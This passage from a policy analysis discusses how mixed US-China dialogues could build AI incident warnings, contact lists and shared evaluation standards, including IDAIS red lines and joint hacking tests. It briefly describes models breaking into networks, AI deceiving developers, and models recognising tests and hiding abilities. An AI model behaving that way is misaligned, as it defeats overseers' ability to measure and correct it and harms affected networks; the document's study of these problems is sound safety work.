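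The group could draft the report form on the same basis. A first report might need only the time of the event, the systems affected, whether the activity had stopped, whether the developer believed it was unintended, and the name of someone who could answer questions. It could omit the model's name and how the model got in, the details that companies and security agencies most want to protect. A longer report could follow once the engineers knew more, as the European code already allows.

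Contact lists might do the most good for the least effort. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told Lim and Kok that designated contact points, rules for classifying incidents and emergency procedures would help both sides clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. Sun also thought the two governments would not need to trust each other first, only to admit that they share some vulnerabilities. Participants in a dialogue can find out which office in each company and ministry should receive a warning, and which of those offices currently have nobody on duty at weekends. They can't make a ministry appoint anyone, and any list will be out of date within a year unless somebody tests it.

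An exercise would test the list and most of the other preparations together. The organisers could divide the participants into an American developer, the US government, the Chinese government and a Chinese company, give each team only the facts it would really have, and time how long the warning takes to arrive. According to Lim and Kok, Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore has more doubt that the two governments will use the system effectively than that they can set it up. An exercise about a mundane incident, such as a leaking statistics portal, would be a better test of whether they will use it than one about nuclear command. It would probably be best for former officials to play the two governments while serving officials watch, since serving officials may feel obliged to give the official answer.

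Information exchange could begin with what Kyle Chan of Brookings calls "selective sharing". The two countries would first exchange limited information about incidents that concern them, perhaps beginning with cases already in the public domain, rather than start by negotiating what each side must disclose. In October, China Daily reported that Chan called this a "piecemeal solution" that the two countries could extend over time. He was talking about official dialogue, but the method suits mixed dialogue even better because nobody needs permission to discuss a public hearing. American engineers could discuss what OpenAI told the Australian parliament, and Chinese engineers could explain how their own rules would have classified the same event and whom they would have called.

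Discussions of public cases could be one-sided, because the best-known disclosures of 2026 came from American companies. Chinese participants would hear a lot about American failures and might have little to offer in exchange. Americans made much the same complaint about the nuclear dialogue. Chinese companies could reciprocate by bringing an incident of their own, perhaps an old one they had already fixed. If they brought nothing after several meetings, the Americans would have good reason to doubt that a private warning would ever come from China.

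### Permission, protection and a promise to answer

Good forms and definitions will not help if companies are afraid to use them. An engineer needs the employer's permission to disclose an incident, and for some details the government's as well, because export controls cover technical information and competition law limits what rival companies may discuss. Chinese engineers must also consider laws on state secrets and data. A serving official at a dialogue can explain these restrictions but can't lift them, and the official's informal encouragement would not be a defence in court.

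A company that admits to an intrusion abroad also takes a legal risk. OpenAI's admission to a friendly government led to a public rebuke from the prime minister and an appearance before a parliamentary committee. If a company made the same admission to Beijing, its staff might face a criminal investigation, and a Chinese company that admitted an intrusion to Washington might face sanctions. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, but that exemption gives no protection in a Chinese court. The two governments could agree not to use a warning as evidence against a company that gave it promptly. They would have to exclude deliberate attacks, and prosecutors in both countries would probably object.

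Governments are also the only parties that can promise to answer a warning. The participants in a dialogue can recommend that the receiving side acknowledge a warning within, say, an hour, and they can use an exercise to show why this matters. After the incidents of 1999, 2001 and 2023, American officials would be right to ask whether the Chinese officer on duty had the authority to acknowledge one. They could find out by sending a test message at an inconvenient time.

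Friendships formed at these meetings may tempt people to bypass their governments. An engineer who discovers that a model has broken into a Chinese company's network might know someone there from a workshop and call them. That could be the fastest way to close the hole, but it could also get both of them investigated. Either government could remove much of this risk on its own by allowing its developers to tell a foreign victim immediately that a model has entered its systems, provided they copy the message to their own authorities. A mixed dialogue would be a good place to draft that permission, because the companies know what such a message has to contain and the officials know what would stop them from signing the permission.

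## What mixed dialogues can deliver on evaluation standards

An incident warning comes after a model has done harm or nearly done it, but an evaluation can show earlier that the model is able to break into networks or help someone make a pathogen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants the official talks to include an exchange of testing practices too. But "common standards" could mean anything from a shared glossary to a promise to hold back every model that fails a particular test. The closer an agreement comes to deciding whether a company may release a model, the more the participants must disclose and the more senior the people who must approve it.

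### Four levels of agreement

| Level | What the parties agree on | What they must disclose | Who must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared terms | What words such as "agent" or "safeguard" mean in a test | Definitions, most of them already public | The participants; governments if the terms enter an official text |
| Shared test methods | How to choose tasks, run a model and score it | Procedures, settings and known flaws; sometimes ways to get the best performance from a model | Employers, and lawyers where export controls may apply |
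| Joint tests of a model | Running the same test on the same model, together or in parallel | The tasks, detailed results and, for a closed model, access to it | The developer of a closed model; governments on sensitive subjects |
| Thresholds and recognition of results | Which result should trigger safeguards or stop a release, and whether to accept the other side's test | Enough evidence for an outsider to trust the result | Governments, or companies if the commitment is voluntary |

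Participants can agree on terminology among themselves, as the Brookings and Tsinghua teams have begun to do. They usually need their employer's consent to share testing methods, because a good description of how to test a model also explains how to draw out more of its capabilities. Joint tests would be easiest to start with open models, which participants can test without a developer's permission.

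Thresholds need more authority because someone has to act when a model crosses one. A company can promise to act, but only a government can compel it to. Recognising the other country's results would mean accepting them instead of repeating the test. This would change little in the United States at present, because it has no compulsory test that a Chinese result could replace.

A threshold is also useful only if models can be measured against it reliably. In Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute gives the example of a model that succeeds on 83 of 100 questions. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of scores to expect from other sets of similar questions, runs from 74 to 89. If two governments had set a limit of 80, this result would not reliably show whether the model was above it. They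 would need a rule for doubtful cases, and the developer would presumably ask for those cases to be decided in its favor.

Governments could also agree on a limit without agreeing on how to test for it. Two governments could declare that no model should help a novice build a biological weapon, and then each could measure "help" in a way that suited its own companies.

### What scientists have agreed unofficially

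The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have produced the best-known limits of this kind. Two Western scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and two Chinese scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, started the series in October 2023. At the second meeting, in Beijing in 2024, the participants proposed "red lines" for AI development. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* says that no system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", act to increase its own power unduly, or substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction. Testers would still have to decide how much help is substantial and how much power is undue.

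Later that year, in Venice, the group wanted developers to demonstrate to their own country's authorities that their systems would not cross such lines. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, an international body could eventually set standards for checking this. The plan's advantage is that companies would show their secrets only to their own government. But until that body existed, one government might accept a demonstration that another would reject.

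The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 dealt with misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and may deceive them. Participants, including Geoffrey Hinton, again urged international cooperation, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The 2026 London meeting focused on cyberattacks and biological misuse. The signatories warned that people with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level hacking capabilities within a year and asked for "robust evaluation capacities", according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

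No developer or government is known to have adopted the Beijing red lines. The scientists presented them to senior Chinese officials and to company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee of the Chinese developer 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, but this did not commit them to adopting the red lines.

The closest thing to adoption is a set of promises that companies made separately. At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, developers signed commitments on identifying and managing risks, and the same year a Chinese state think tank got 17 companies to sign a similar text. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes both. But OpenAI and Anthropic had published their own safety frameworks in 2023, before the Beijing meeting, so the companies did not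 need to get the idea from the scientists. The US government's rejection of global AI rules also makes an official version of the red lines unlikely for now.

The more modest aim of the Singapore Consensus is to agree on what safety researchers should study. The first edition followed a conference in April 2025 and covered three areas: assessing risk, building trustworthy systems, and controlling them after release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) added a fourth, society's ability to withstand misuse and failures, because incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

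The 2026 edition came out of a mixed dialogue with an unusually good range of participants. Its contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta, as well as Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group. People from the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes and the EU's AI Office also contributed, all in a personal capacity. The list includes nobody from the US government. Xu and Sun complained in 2024 that AI dialogues had too few engineers and company staff, a problem this dialogue avoided.

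Agreement was presumably easier because a list of research priorities doesn't commit a company to anything. Casper and Mindermann call the text a scientific consensus and "not a policy document", so it would be unfair to judge it by formal adoptions. A better measure would be whether governments and companies have since paid for the research. Singapore's government has supported two conferences, but it is unclear whether the 2025 priorities changed anyone else's budget. The 2026 edition also acknowledges that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and more research would not have made them use those methods.

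Some of the most useful common ground has appeared without a joint statement. Jack Clark saw a similarity between Anthropic's results on extreme risks and those of Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose director sits on the Singapore Consensus's steering committee. This suggests that Chinese and American testers can reach compatible conclusions while working separately. It is weaker evidence than a joint test, because the two organisations may have used some of the same public tasks, and an error in those tasks would affect both sets of results. Participants in a mixed dialogue could check for this overlap by asking the two teams to compare their tasks and settings.

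### What governments have tested together

The main official forum for this work is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until late 2025. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists the network's ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

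The network has published three joint exercises. American, British and Singaporean testers ran a pilot in November 2024. A larger group tested models in several languages and on cyber security in February 2025. The third, in July 2025, examined AI agents, which can use software tools to carry out a task. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found no later published exercise and noted that the United States was absent from the third.

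*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the July exercise in detail. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in English and eight other languages. Two models acted as agents with simulated tools, so that a successful fraud would harm no one. Human reviewers and two other models then judged whether each agent had behaved safely.

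The Canadian team's results in Farsi show why the method matters. One model behaved safely in 57.1% of tasks in English but only 47.4% in Farsi. Another model resisted certain attacks better in Farsi, but the testers suspected this was only because it was worse at following malicious instructions in that language. They expected such models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of it improved. A government that saw only the scores might have missed this risk and relaxed its guard too soon.

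Britain led the hacking strand. Testers from Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on two public sets of tasks, Cybench (40 professional-level challenges) and Intercode (79). In each task, the model searches a computer system or file for a hidden piece of text. The testers gave it ten attempts and then varied settings such as the randomness of its answers and the amount of text it could process.

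The choice of task set affected the models' success more than any other factor. Doubling the text they could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (word fragments), barely helped. The testers also found faults in the test. One task's instructions said to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", so four of ten attempts failed. More generally, problems with the test environment appeared in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's, though a better model could often have worked around them.

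The report's analysis shows that more randomness made Model E worse and hardly affected Model F, but its list of key findings reverses the two models. Readers can spot the mistake only because the testers published so much detail. If the two governments had exchanged just the key findings, each might have set up its next test badly.

These exercises got as far as joint testing, but they were meant to improve methods, and they set no threshold. Seah and colleagues do not even name the models. The members have since concentrated on guidance. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement, including that testers should state their purpose in advance, report uncertainty and check how a model performs in different languages. The members could not agree on how flexible report templates should be, and they left open what information to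 share. The first full guidance document followed in July 2026, about 20 months after the network began, and China and the United States should not expect to go faster.

Rivals would also find it harder to agree on how to divide the work. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes in charge of each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the agents exercise, but neither Kenya nor Canada has a documented role in running models. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to write tasks for the other to run and score. They could more easily run the same test separately and exchange the results, which would also make it harder for either to adjust the outcome.

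The United States takes part in the network's discussions of method, though not always in its testing. CAISI, the American testing centre, hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025. Its parent standards agency, NIST (2026), wrote that the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. China's institutes presumably have their own interests, and it is better for participants in a dialogue to admit such interests than to pretend that test methods are neutral.

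China and the United States already meet in an official body that writes AI standards, SC 42, which the international standards organisations ISO and IEC run jointly. National standards bodies vote on its texts, and companies take part through them. Its best-known standards define AI vocabulary and describe how an organisation should manage its AI systems. SC 42 is therefore well suited to shared terms and settled methods, but not to developing a new test of hacking ability, because a standard usually takes years and the models change every few months. A mixed dialogue could try out a method first and send it to the committee once it was stable.

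### Which subjects rivals can share

In April 2025, Bucknall and colleagues published the most systematic attempt to sort technical safety work by the risks of cooperating on it. Their four criteria were whether cooperation might advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets about other sensitive technology, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by planting a hidden weakness in shared software.

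They applied these criteria to four areas. They judged protocols (written procedures and good practice) and verification (ways to check a claim about an AI system) easier for rivals than evaluations and shared infrastructure, such as software and computing power.

Protocols received the lowest rating, "minimal", on every criterion, because they mostly record what both sides already know. Verification received the same rating for its effects on capabilities. Confirming how much computing power a company used, for instance, does not teach anybody to build a better model. The researchers were slightly more worried that inspectors might learn about a data centre's security, or that a partner might build a way to cheat into the verification tools. They suggested developing the tools in public and paying people to find flaws.

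Infrastructure rated worse because people can use it for other purposes. A computing cluster for safety research could also train a dangerous model. Evaluations rated "moderate" for the exposure of secrets, since seriously testing whether a model can help with weapons may require expert knowledge of weapons. Evaluations can also help a rival improve its models. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their systems. Someone who wants a dangerous ability can also use a test of that ability to measure progress.

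The ranking is useful but easy to misread. It covers only risks, and a subject may be safe to discuss because it matters little. The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not experimental results, and several of the researchers have a stake in cooperation. Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the IDAIS meetings, and Bengio helped to found the meetings. The 2026 Singapore Consensus cites the paper when it describes safety research as an area of mutual interest, but Sören Mindermann helped to write both, so the Consensus is not independent support for the paper.

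The details are more encouraging for mixed dialogues than the ranking is. Bucknall and colleagues see little danger in work on making tests more reliable, or in tests for false or biased content. They also think general testing software carries less risk than the tests themselves. They discuss thresholds as part of protocols, which are among the safest subjects. Participants in a dialogue could therefore talk quite freely about how much hacking ability is too much, even though only governments and companies can commit to a threshold.

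### Why testers hold things back

Secrecy also protects the test. Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, which may include the questions and answers of any published test. A model's score is then a poor guide to how it would handle a new problem. Testers can plant a distinctive string of characters in a published test to help detect this. But the Canadian institute, in its paper for Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, considers it difficult to keep public material out of training data and recommends withholding a large part of any test. Testers in two countries therefore have a good reason, unrelated to espionage, to keep tasks from each other.

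Some models can also recognise that they are being tested, which Casper and Mindermann describe as an increasingly practical problem. Such a model might hide an ability or behave better than it would in normal use. An American and a Chinese team could both test the same model in good faith and get different results because one test looked more artificial. They could learn a lot by comparing which features let the model recognise each test. But they should probably not publish those features, because later models might learn from them.

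American standards are unsettled. On 3 August 2026 the White House announced that it had finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the tests cover hacking ability. But the administration did not disclose the document, the measures or the starting date, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

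The framework was still unpublished in September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued under freedom-of-information law and reached an agreement with the administration that month. But the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

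There are good reasons to keep the hacking tasks confidential, and the June order already provided for a classified benchmark. There seems to be less reason to keep the public from knowing what the framework is for or when companies will start to use it. In a mixed dialogue, an American engineer who has used the framework may be unable to describe it because of the secrecy, and one who hasn't used it can't say whether a method proposed to Chinese colleagues fits American practice. The Chinese participants may reasonably ask which American standard they are supposed to be compatible with. A serving US official could help by telling the group which parts of the framework it may discuss.

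### Sorting the parts of a hacking test

Suppose a mixed dialogue wants to compare how the two countries test whether a model can break into computer networks. The test is not a single secret. It has many parts, and some of them are already on the internet. The Canadian institute distinguishes between what testers should tell the public, what they can tell trusted bodies such as governments, and what only the developer needs. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, similarly argues that the two institutes should share some kinds of information with their network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. For two rivals, the division might look like this:

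| Part of the test | Who could see it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, definition of success and scoring rules | Anyone | Nobody can interpret a score without them |
| Public tasks, model settings and known faults | Anyone | Others can repeat the test and correct it |
| Overall scores of released models, with margins of error | Anyone | They show whether two teams' methods agree |
| Unpublished tasks on artificial networks | Vetted testers | Developers could train models on published tasks |
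| Records of a model's attempts, without reusable attack code | Vetted testers | They show why a model failed or succeeded |
| Ways around a model's safeguards | The developer first; vetted testers after a repair | Criminals could use them |
| Techniques that greatly improve a model's hacking | Not shared between rivals | They would improve the rival's models too |
| Tasks that use unrepaired flaws in real software | Not shared, except to warn whoever can repair the flaw | The task is itself a weapon |
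| Classified tasks and access to unreleased models | Not shared | Governments and developers would refuse |

The open parts are enough for a first meeting. An American and a Chinese team could each run Cybench on the same open model, with the same settings, and bring their scores. They would not need to write the software, because CAISI has published a version of Cybench that a team in Shanghai could download. The network's testers used that version, although the United States took no part in their exercise. If the scores differed, the engineers could look for the cause, which might be as simple as a misnamed file. The teams would learn little about the most dangerous models, because many public tests are now too easy for current models, but they would learn whether they could trust each other's procedures.

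Exchanges among vetted testers are harder because someone has to vet them. The Canadian institute would trust members of the international network with some sensitive findings, but China is not a member. The American and Chinese governments could each approve a short list of people, though one government's approval may mean little to the other's security agencies. Alternatively, a tester in a third country could hold the unpublished tasks, run them on models from both countries and return only the scores. Singapore is an obvious candidate, since it has led joint tests and brings Chinese and American developers together. Beijing might still object that Singapore's institute belongs to the same network as the American one.

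Technology may eventually reduce the need for trust. Bucknall and colleagues mention early trials of secure computing environments in which testers can evaluate a model without revealing the test data. A developer would still want to know what kind of tasks the environment contained before submitting its model, and engineers from both sides could use a dialogue to work out the least information that would have to be shared.

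Serving officials would be most useful for distinguishing what vetted testers may see from what nobody should share. An engineer may know that a prompt makes a model better at hacking without knowing that an intelligence agency considers the prompt sensitive. Officials can warn their own country's participants before the meeting, so that nobody has to interrupt a conversation and thereby reveal which question was sensitive.
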